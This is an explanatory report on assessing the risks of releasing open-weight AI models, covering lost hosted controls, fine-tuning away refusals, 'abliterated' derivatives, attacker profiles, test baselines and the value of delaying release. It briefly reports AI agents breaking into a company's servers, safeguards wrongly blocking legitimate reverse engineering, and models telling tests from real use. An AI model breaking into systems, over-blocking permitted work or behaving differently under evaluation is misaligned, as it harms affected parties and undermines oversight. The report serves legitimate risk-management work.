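# Risk assessment for open-weight AI models: cyber misuse, catastrophic misuse and intellectual property

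## Open weights and what a developer gives up by releasing them

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. They can then run the model on their own machines, change it and pass it on. A closed-weight model stays on computers that its provider controls, and the public can use it only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Moonshot AI's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama are open-weight, while Anthropic's Claude is closed-weight.

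Before publishing weights, a developer or an outside reviewer tries to estimate what harm people could do with the model. The main worries are cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and infringement of intellectual property. The estimate matters more than it would for a hosted service because nobody can recall weights after publication, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the *International AI Safety Report*.

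### Weights, fine-tuning and derivatives

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and ends with a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The weights are mostly the multipliers in that calculation, and training sets their values. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text and measures how badly it predicted the continuation. The program then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over a huge amount of text. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights and fills a file of more than five gigabytes, while Kimi K3, from 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights.

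Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on far less data. Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion word fragments, then turned it into a chat assistant by training it on 27,540 example prompts and answers, and then on human comparisons of its responses. Developers teach a model to decline harmful requests in much the same way. The tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, the same editable numbers that produce the rest of the model's behavior, so someone who has the weights can train it away.

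A derivative is a model that someone makes by fine-tuning a released model, merging it with another or compressing it to fit smaller hardware. Most of the uses that Bengio and colleagues list are benign, such as adapting a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking. Other derivatives are made so that the model no longer refuses requests. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The term is slang for a model with its refusals removed. The number of listings doesn't show how many people use these models or for what.

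### Open-weight and open source

People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few demands on users, whereas most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach conditions. Meta's Llama licence, for instance, rules out certain uses. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, examined sixteen notable open releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

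The parts missing from an open-weight release affect risk unevenly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes the model itself from components that help outsiders analyse its risks (training data, documentation, evaluation results) and components that help them build a similar model (training code and settings). The weights and a program to run them are usually enough for someone who wants to misuse a model. Missing training data is more of a problem for people who want to check what went into the model.

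### The controls that a hosted service keeps

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use. Some safeguards, such as trained refusals, are inside the weights, while others, such as filters and account checks, are outside them. The outside safeguards work because every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers. CBS News reports that when Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models and gains from such stories, but the example still shows that a provider can act on misuse when it can see the activity.

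| Control | On a hosted service | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The provider can verify customers, turn some away and ban others. | Anyone with a copy can use it. The developer can vet those who download from its own page, but they can pass the file on. |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs screen prompts and answers and block some of them. | The developer can publish a filter with the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch it on. |
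| Usage logs | The provider can search its records for signs of misuse. | The developer has no view of copies running elsewhere. |
| Rate limits | The provider caps how much an account can send. | Hardware and money set the only cap. |
| Updates | The provider corrects a flaw once, for every user. | The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old one still works. |
| Withdrawal | The provider can switch the model off. | The developer and hosting sites can delete their own copies and nobody else's. |

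Some of this loss is partial. Large models need more computing power than ordinary consumer machines have, so many people use them through a company that hosts the weights, and that company can keep logs and ban accounts as the developer could have done. Airbnb, for example, says it runs its Chinese open-weight models only through approved US-based service providers, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. But these controls now depend on a third party, and determined attackers can choose a lax host or rent hardware and run the model themselves.

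Bengio and colleagues judge that removing copies of a model from the big hosting sites is also a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find a copy saved or uploaded elsewhere. Companies that build a downloaded model into their own products inherit its flaws, and the developer cannot make them install the fix.

Bengio and colleagues conclude from the research that attackers still get past the safeguards of closed models at a high rate. But a provider that notices a successful attack on a hosted model can close the attacker's account and patch the filter, while a developer can do neither for a model that has been downloaded.

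### Between a closed service and a free download

*Open or closed* is too coarse a description of the choice, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls it a false dichotomy. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the model. Google's Flamingo is an example.
- Hosted access: people use the model through one application, as with the image generator Midjourney.
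- Access through a programming interface (API): customers' own software sends requests to the provider, as with Claude 4.
- Fine-tuning through an API: customers can also adapt the model to their needs while it stays with the provider. OpenAI has offered this for GPT-5.
- Downloadable weights: Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1.
- Weights, data and code, with restrictions on use: BLOOM, which a research community of over a thousand people built in the open.
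- Weights, data and code without restrictions. Solaiman counts GPT-J, from the research collective EleutherAI, as fully open.

At each of the first four levels, the provider can track users, limit their requests and cut them off. It loses all of these controls at the next level, where users can download the weights. The levels beyond that mostly add material for study and replication.

A developer can combine these levels with gating, which means approving users one by one, and staged release, which means widening access over time. Gating is dependable on a hosted service, where the provider can revoke access. Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, considered it unreliable for downloads because researchers share files with people they know and the developer cannot monitor this, though she thought it still had some value as a barrier. She cites Stable Diffusion, a 2022 image generator, as a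 staged release that failed. Its developer, Stability AI, began with a hosted version and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days.

### From GPT-2 to the models of 2026

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to release a language model in stages. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model, citing the risk of malicious use, and published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It released versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI's account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), presents the intervals as time to analyse risks and benefits before releasing the next size. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it had just published, could still change its decision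 about releasing the largest model.

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" of GPT-2. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that motivated people could replicate a model that had not been released. Several had already replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part, according to CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology. One replica appeared that August and cost about $50,000 in computing. GPT-2's prose was rough and tended to wander, so there may have been little misuse to prevent, which makes the episode weak evidence for or against releasing models in stages.

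Meta announced the first Llama model on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers, who had to apply for access and were considered case by case, under a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone uploaded the weights to a file-sharing network, and a link on the message board 4chan helped them spread. Meta sent takedown requests and Hugging Face complied, but by then copies were circulating in online AI communities. In July 2023, Meta released the Llama 2 weights under a licence that allowed many commercial uses.

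In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, considered whether the government should restrict open model weights. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers three options: restricting the availability of weights, monitoring the field and preparing to respond, or accepting or promoting openness. NTIA advised against restriction "at this time". It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, act on it, and keep the option of restricting certain classes of model later.

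The agency's reasons were mostly that too little was known. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* describes marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow, as extremely difficult to quantify. It suggests watching the leading closed models as an early warning, since open models would probably match them within months or years. Organisations that commented estimated the delay at six months to a year and a half. NTIA also conceded that, if it waited, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous models had been released.

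The US government has broadly kept to that approach. In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that a White House plan for voluntary review of advanced models would exempt open ones. The Hindustan Times reports that officials have since discussed requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models but have stopped short of restricting those models.

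OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first such release since GPT-2. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, among them GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the public release of the first closed model with an equal or better score on a combined index of tests and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

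Those figures understate the gap a little, because laboratories may reach a score privately well before they release anything. The gap has also not narrowed steadily by the same method, which put Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in 2025. The larger change is that a model a few months behind can now do much more, because the closed models ahead of it are so much stronger. The gap also depends on the skill. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026, as Hedlin reports, that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

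### What a refusal to release would cost

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and Bengio and colleagues point out that published weights let people with far smaller budgets study, test and adapt systems they could not afford to build. Users can also run a model on their own devices and keep sensitive data there. Open models put pressure on prices too. In September 2026 Mozilla placed the best open model three points behind the leading closed one on a widely used index, at 60 per cent of the price. Open weights can also help defenders. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026, because the safeguards on closed models had wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack. That month more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not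 to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. Nvidia is not a neutral party, since it sells the chips that run such models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is not neutral either. He disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely.

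## What a risk assessment has to cover

Before testing a model, an assessor has to decide which harms to consider, who might cause them, how the model would help, what to compare it with, and what to assume about what the tests can't measure. Without those decisions, a score means little. For example, if a model answers 70 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly, that could matter a great deal if the people of concern have a laboratory but lack the knowledge, and hardly at all if they already know the virology and need somewhere to do the work.

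A risk assessment needs to define each harm narrowly. "Cyber risk" covers finding flaws in software, writing malware and tricking employees out of their passwords, and each involves different attackers and calls for different defences. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that researchers often lump such threats together, which hides what they disagree about.

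Once the assessor has identified the harm and the people involved, they can list the steps from downloading the model to causing the harm, and mark those where the model would help. Such lists already exist in cybersecurity. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's goal. Often only a few steps are hard enough to stop anyone, and a model adds the most risk if it helps with those. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about biological weapons, noting that a language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that the same information is on the internet and obtaining it may not be a major obstacle.

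### Six steps for estimating added risk

Kapoor and colleagues estimate the marginal risk of a release using a framework based on threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. Some of them worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, so they had a stake in the conclusions. They wrote as individuals, however, not for their employers.

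The framework has six steps. For example, an assessor could work through them before a release for spear phishing, in which an attacker writes to a particular person under a false identity to get a password or a payment.

1. Threat. The assessor names the misuse, the people who would carry it out and the resources they have. Here, a small criminal group downloads the model, strips out its refusals, gives it public information about a company's staff and has it write a separate email to each of them. A state intelligence agency would need its own entry, since it can pay people to write the messages and has other ways in.
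2. Existing risk. Criminals already send such emails, and some write them with the help of closed models. The assessor looks for figures on how many messages a group can send, how many recipients fall for them and what each message costs to write.
3. Existing defences. Filters in email services and operating systems catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them, as Kapoor and colleagues note. Many employers also require a second login check, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen password.
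4. Evidence of added risk. A convincing email from the model proves little, because attackers could already write convincing emails. A better test would send messages written with the new model and messages written with existing tools through the same filters to similar groups of volunteers. If just as many people click but each message costs a tenth as much, a group that could afford to write to 100 people can now write to 1,000, and the added risk lies in the volume.
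5. Ease of defending. Defenders can adapt, sometimes by using the same model. An email provider could generate thousands of sample messages with the published weights and train its filter to recognise them. The assessor estimates how long this would take and who would go without. A large provider can protect all its customers at once, while a small firm that runs its own mail server may wait much longer.
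6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The estimate might assume that filters catch model-written messages as reliably as human ones, and that running the model will go on costing what it costs today. Writing this down tells later readers when to redo the work. If running costs fall tenfold, the calculation in step 4 no longer holds.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found only one complete. Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing, for instance, did not cover existing defences, evidence of added risk, or uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself whether open models have made society less safe.

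The risk that open models add differs from one harm to another. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws automatically, partly because tools for this had existed for years and defenders could use them too. They assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, and that stronger models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. Models have improved so much since then that an assessor would have to test both assumptions again.

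They found a considerable added risk of fake sexual images of real people. People had already fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, many of the models ran on a laptop or a phone, and good defences were hard to think of. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper of MIT later quoted a similar finding from the Internet Watch Foundation, which has studied AI-generated images of child abuse. Offenders preferred open models because they could run them offline, where nobody moderates the content.

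Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only the dangers someone has thought of, and that it has no way of weighing added risk against the benefits of openness or the downsides of withholding the model. It therefore does not settle whether to release a model. It also deals only with deliberate misuse, so accidents need separate treatment.

### Environment, threat, capability and resilience

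Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, pay more attention to the conditions under which people will use a model. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops GLM-5.3. They judge a release along four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where people run the model, for what purpose and under what rules. A provider can set conditions for a hosted model, but a downloaded one may end up in a hospital, a bank or somebody's bedroom.
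- Threat source: who or what could set off the harm. This includes malicious users, honest users who make mistakes, and faults in the model itself.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do without its safeguards. For open weights, Tse and colleagues count everything that a well-resourced group could get out of the model by training it further.
- Societal resilience: how well a society withstands and recovers from the harm. DNA suppliers that screen their orders, for example, make it harder to turn advice about pathogens into a weapon.

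A release is unacceptable when the environment, the threats and the model's capability together create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula for this and ask for an overall judgement, which places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. Publishing weights makes the environment less controlled and increases the threats, so they conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

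Resilience is the hardest of the four to apply. Tse and colleagues write that the same model can be acceptable in one society but not in another. But open weights become available in every country at once, including those with the weakest defences, so it is unclear whose resilience the assessor should measure.

Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in rules it can accept. The framework calls for only light checks on models well below the closed frontier, which would suit a company whose models tend to trail it, and it presents Z.AI's handling of GLM-5.3 as an example to follow. But the lower danger threshold for open weights would constrain Z.AI more than its closed competitors. Tse and colleagues also leave out the risk of people losing control of a model, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Anyone who adopts the framework should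 check whether such evidence has since appeared.

Under threat source, Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model into four tiers:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published tricks and ready-made tools to get around refusals.
- Skilled developers have a single powerful machine and use publicly available software to fine-tune or edit the model.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build larger systems around it.
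- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to the developer's.

One of these groups can make misuse easier for another. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result, and an ordinary user can then download a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. People already share such models, including thousands of "abliterated" ones on Hugging Face. Because the skilled work only has to be done once and copying is easy, an assessor who tests only what an ordinary user could do with the original model will underestimate the danger.

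The argument has limits. A state agency that adapts a model for its own operations has little reason to share it, and an altered copy of a very large model is of little use to someone who can't rent the hardware or find a lax hosting provider. It is therefore reasonable to assume the skill of the best group likely to publish its work, and the hardware available to the person who uses it.

### Describing the attacker in more detail

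AI developers' descriptions of attackers are often vague. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collected these descriptions from the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. Magic, a coding company, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Others referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attackers. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had also largely published no descriptions, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

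Vagueness about the attackers makes tests hard to design and results hard to compare. Unless evaluators know how much time and money the attackers have, they can't tell whether to give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred. Two laboratories may both report that a model adds little risk when one assumed the attackers were undergraduates and the other assumed they were trained virologists.

Zhang's remedy is to describe each attacker before testing starts, using six attributes with four or five tiers each. He works out two examples: a radicalised microbiology researcher who acts alone and a criminal group of five.

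| Attribute | Lowest and highest tier | Lone researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types prompts into existing services; makes breakthroughs in the field | 2 of 5: runs their own copy of a model | 3 of 5: builds software around models |
| Knowledge of the harmful field | None; intuitive mastery | 3 of 5: some specific expertise | 2 of 5: knows the concepts |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster; an institution of 100 or more | 1 of 5: acts alone | 2 of 5: a few people with an informal leader |
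| Infrastructure | Public resources; large permanent facilities | 2 of 4: access to a university laboratory | 3 of 4: purpose-built and under their own control |
| Money | Under $1,000; over $10 million | 1 of 5: under $1,000 | 3 of 5: $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | Under a day; over six months | 4 of 5: one to six months | 2 of 5: a day to a week |

A company policy might call both the researcher and the criminals "moderately capable", but the model needs different tests for each. The researcher already knows the biology and would mainly want help with planning, so evaluators should set planning tasks and recruit people with advanced training in the field. The criminals know little about their targets, so evaluators should measure how much faster they can learn about them with the model's help.

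Zhang based the boundaries between tiers on real cases where he could. The money tiers, for example, draw on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. But his examples show that the tiers are hard to apply. He puts the researcher in tier 2, although the researcher's minimal experience of AI beyond consumer chat services fits tier 1 better. He puts the criminals in tier 3, which is meant for people who own and operate their infrastructure, although they rent theirs. The taxonomy began as a master's project, and Zhang did not test whether several assessors would place the same attacker in the same tiers. For now it is most useful as a list of what to specify about an attacker.

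### Why open weights need their own evaluations

Existing evaluation practices mostly come from work on closed models, and *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that they miss risks specific to open weights. It makes sense to test a hosted model as customers will encounter it, with its refusals and filters working and the provider watching for abuse. But people who download a model choose which of its protections to keep. Testing the intact version therefore provides little evidence about how the model will behave for people who remove those protections, who are the users an assessor should worry about.

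Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to consider the full range of versions that others could make from the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement from an international meeting on AI safety, calls for worst-case assessments to cover malicious fine-tuning. Developers can simulate this by training their own model on dangerous tasks.

Few developers meet the standard that Paskov and colleagues propose. Of the 37 families of open-weight models they reviewed, all released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four of their criteria and most met none. The criteria were published after those models came out, so developers could not have aimed for them, but a well-tested model would probably have met at least one anyway.

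Testing an altered version of a model usually means training one, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that this takes a lot of computing power when thousands of derivatives exist. A developer can't test them all and has to pick a few that represent the most dangerous changes. The results also go out of date, so Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the developer changes the model's training data, training methods, design, tools or release method.

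Even thorough tests leave doubt about whether a model is safe. Zhang cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Tse and colleagues add that leading models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that tests may not reveal everything such a model can do.

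### Choosing what to compare the model with

The choice of baseline can decide the result. In the invented example below, novices using a new open-weight model complete 52 of 100 harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of an attack. The table gives the scores of similar novices with other kinds of help.

| Help available | Tasks completed | What the new model seems to add |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 20 | 32 tasks, a large increase |
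| Best open-weight model already published | 45 | 7 tasks, a small increase |
| Best closed-weight model, safeguards off | 60 | Nothing, since it is 8 tasks behind |

An opponent of the release could accurately quote the top row, and the developer could accurately quote the bottom one. To choose between the rows, the assessor has to ask what the attackers would use if the developer didn't release the model. Novices who can't get past a closed service's filters would probably use the open-weight model they already have, so for them the new model adds 7 tasks.

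The comparison with the closed model is the easiest to misuse, because the public can't use that model with its safeguards off. If filters and account bans reduce the novices' score with it from 60 to 35, the new model lets them complete 17 more tasks. The assessor also has to measure how much the safeguards reduce the score. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safer, since people do get around their safeguards.

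Comparing a model with web search is a poor way to measure how much one more release would change the risk, because attackers already have better tools than web search. The comparison is still worth including because it shows how much AI as a whole has changed the risk. That change may be large even if each release adds only a little.

OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss, reported by Zhang, illustrate the problem. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model and about level with the leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. By either comparison, it added little on this test. But the best models, open and closed, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the model would probably have looked alarming compared with a novice using a search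 engine. According to Zhang, OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

Comparisons of language models with web search have given different results over time. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 which found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. Zhang reports that in March 2026, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley found that novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only a search engine. The studies differed in design as well as in the models they tested, so better AI may not explain all of the change. Even so, an assessor can't rely on the 2024 results for a model released now.

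The scoring method can also affect whether open or closed models look stronger. On one part of CTI-REALM, a cybersecurity benchmark, the median open-weight model led the median closed one by 0.63 to 0.43 under the original scoring. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) replaced the scoring method, and the closed models then led by 0.70 to 0.63. But the best open model and the best closed model were never more than 0.04 apart on any of the new measures. Attackers would pick the best model they could get, so an assessment should compare the best models rather than the median ones.

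The assessor should also record the exact version of each model and the date of the test. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model and repeat the test years later, while a provider may change or withdraw a closed one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends acknowledging this difference when comparing open and closed models, and reporting how evaluators accessed a model separately from how it behaved.

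### Harm that nobody intends

People can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes doesn't intend to change what the model refuses, but the training alters the same weights that produce the refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues showing that fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the data is harmless. A developer can check for this before release by fine-tuning the model on several ordinary datasets and repeating the refusal tests after each one.

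Tse and colleagues also warn that if many products rely on one open-weight model, a bias or security weakness in it can make them all fail in the same way. Separate filters published with the weights are more useful against such flaws than against attackers, because honest users have no reason to switch them off.

### A checklist

A complete assessment contains:

- the specific harms it covers, including accidents and infringement of intellectual property, and the reasons for leaving any out;
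- a description of each kind of attacker, with their skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time, and whether they would be likely to share an altered copy;
- the steps from download to damage for each harm, showing where the model would help and which steps stop most people;
- the present level of each harm and the defences against it;
- test results for the model as released, for versions without safeguards, and for versions trained toward dangerous tasks;
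- the cost of running the model and the hardware it needs;
- results for web search, existing open-weight models and closed models, from the same tasks and scoring, and an explanation of which comparison decides the matter;
- the effect of ordinary fine-tuning on the safeguards, and any known flaws that other products would inherit;
- what defenders could do in response, how long they would need and who would remain exposed;
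- the benefits of the release and the cost of withholding the model;
- the risk that has built up over earlier releases, as well as the amount that this one adds;
- who carried out the assessment, what they stand to gain, and what outsiders were able to check;
- the main assumptions, the uncertainty in each estimate, and the changes that would require new tests before release.

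## How irreversibility changes the assessment

A developer can't take back a dangerous model once it has published the weights, although it can still publish a safe model that it held back by mistake. For this reason, Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases one-directional. Because nobody can fully correct an error after release, the assessor has to allow for tools and training methods that don't exist yet, and to give more weight to the most harmful derivative than to the average one. The assessor should also count the value of waiting, which gives the developer time to learn more about the model.

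### Errors that nobody can correct

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to catch any danger before release, while the provider of a hosted model can also catch it after launch. Tse and colleagues write that if a published model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the wider ecosystem has to respond, including hosting sites and the companies that build on the model. A mistaken release can also affect other developers. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers may be able to study open weights to find flaws in similar closed models.

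*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, warns that people may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it. A clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters, though the report goes slightly too far in arguing that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. If each of ten releases had a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, all ten would pass without one about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the chance were 20 per cent, the figure would be 11 per cent. Ten releases without a disaster are therefore a reason to doubt that the risk is 20 per cent, but hardly a reason to doubt that it is 5 per cent, and the next model will probably be more capable than those ten.

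### Methods that arrive after the release

An assessor tests a model with the tools available at the time, but people can keep improving it for as long as they have the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in AI capability increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it do more computation before it answers. Anyone who still has an old model's weights can try new techniques of this kind as they appear.

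People can also connect a model to other software. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* gives the example of ChemCrow, which combines a language model with 17 expert-designed chemistry tools to carry out tasks in organic synthesis, drug discovery and materials design. An assessor who tested only the language model would have learned little about what the combination could do.

A model therefore needs to score well below the threshold for concern on a danger test. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the model scores 40. If a later method adds 15 points, the model will be over the threshold and still in circulation. To judge how large the margin should be, an assessor could test a two-year-old open-weight model twice, once with the tools available at its release and once with current ones. The difference would roughly show how much a model can gain after release, although a newer model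 may gain more or less.

The danger can also shrink after release, because defences adapt and a published model adds little risk once attackers have something better. The assessor should therefore estimate how long the danger would last as well as how large it could become.

### Why the worst derivative counts most

If a customer fine-tunes a hosted model into something dangerous, the provider can delete that version. A dangerous version of a downloadable model stays available, and people looking for one will choose it over the harmless versions.

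The more often people modify a model, the more likely it is that someone produces a seriously dangerous version. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. After 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one such version exists is 63 per cent, and after 5,000 it is over 99 per cent. An assessor who examined 20 of these derivatives at random would have only a 2 per cent chance of seeing a dangerous one, and would probably conclude, correctly, that the typical derivative is harmless. Dangerous versions are also difficult to remove afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

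The calculation assumes success is a matter of luck. If the model lacks an essential ability that fine-tuning can't supply, a million attempts may all fail. Good tamper resistance would also lower the chance that each attempt succeeds. So the assessor needs to estimate the most anyone could achieve with the weights, rather than average over existing derivatives.

### What waiting is worth

Economists call the ability to postpone an investment a real option. *Acquisition of Project-Specific Assets with Bayesian Updating* (2019) explains that waiting is valuable when a decision is irreversible and its payoff uncertain, because new information may change the decision. Waiting has this value only if it brings new information. In the paper's model, waiting is worth less when the information is noisier, because the truth takes longer to emerge.

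The following example is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. A developer has a model with a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. Over 36 months, publishing it would bring benefits of 60. If it is dangerous, it would also cause harm of 1,000. Both accrue evenly, so in any three months the model brings benefits of 5 and, if dangerous, harm of about 83. The developer has three choices:

- It can publish the weights now.
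- It can test the model for three months and publish it if it passes. The test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. Out of 100 such models, 5 are dangerous and the test stops 4 of them, so 96 pass, including one dangerous one. The 33 months that remain are worth benefits of 55 and, for a dangerous model, harm of about 917.
- It can offer the model as a hosted service now, with no prior test. If the model is dangerous, the developer is certain to discover this and withdraw it after three months.

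| Choice | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 60 | 5% × 1,000 = 50 | 10 |
| Test first | 96% × 55 = 52.8 | 1% × 917 = 9.2 | about 44 |
| Host now | 5 + (95% × 55) = 57.3 | 5% × 83 = 4.2 | about 53 |

The result for publishing now depends on the 5 per cent estimate. At 6 per cent the release is worth nothing, and at 7 per cent it is worth minus 10. Few assessors could tell 5 per cent from 7 per cent, so the small positive figure is weak support for publishing now.

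Testing first is worth more than publishing at once because the test catches dangerous models. If it caught half of them, the release would be worth about 31. If it caught none, the release would be worth 9, slightly less than publishing at once. False alarms matter less. If the test also blocked one safe model in ten, the value of testing first would fall from 44 to 38. The case for testing also depends on the danger being reasonably likely. If the chance of danger were 0.5 per cent instead of 5, publishing now would be worth 55 and testing first about 54, because the delay would lose slightly more value than the test saved.

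The hosted model has the better result only because the example treats withdrawal as certain. If the developer discovered the danger in only half of the cases where it existed, and otherwise left the model running, its result would drop to about 32, well below the result of testing first. Three months of observation would also reveal little about harms that take a year to prepare. The example also assumes that hosting provides the same benefits as public weights, although some users need to run or study the model themselves. If hosting provided less than about five-sixths of those benefits, testing and then publishing would be better.

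*Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (2024) models a more general version of the choice between hosting and publishing, in which a buyer pays for information about two products before choosing one. If the choice is final, the buyer has to do all their learning beforehand, but if they can return the product at a cost, they keep learning while using it, from better information than they had before. A developer that hosts a model is in a similar position to a buyer who can return the product, and it can still publish the weights later as part of a staged release.

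### When a rival will publish anyway

Now suppose that a rival will publish the weights of an equally capable model at the end of month four, whatever the developer does. From then on, the rival's model will bring the same benefits and harm, so the developer counts only the benefits and harm before that point. Kapoor and colleagues say that assessors can measure marginal risk against a hypothetical situation as well as the present one, which allows for this kind of comparison.

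Publishing now is worth 10 over 36 months, so four months of it are worth 10 × 4/36, or about 1.1. If the developer tests first, its model is available for one month before the rival's. The expected benefit for that month is 96 per cent of 60/36, or 1.6, and the expected harm is 1 per cent of 1,000/36, or about 0.3, for a net value of about 1.3. Testing first is still better, but by only about 0.2, compared with about 34 before.

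This result depends on when the rival will publish and how certain it is to do so. If the rival published after three and a half months, releasing now would be worth 1.0 and waiting 0.7, so releasing now would become the better choice. But if there were a one-in-ten chance that the rival never published, releasing now would be worth 2.0 and waiting 5.6. A developer that justifies a quick release by pointing to a rival should therefore have good evidence about what the rival will publish and when.

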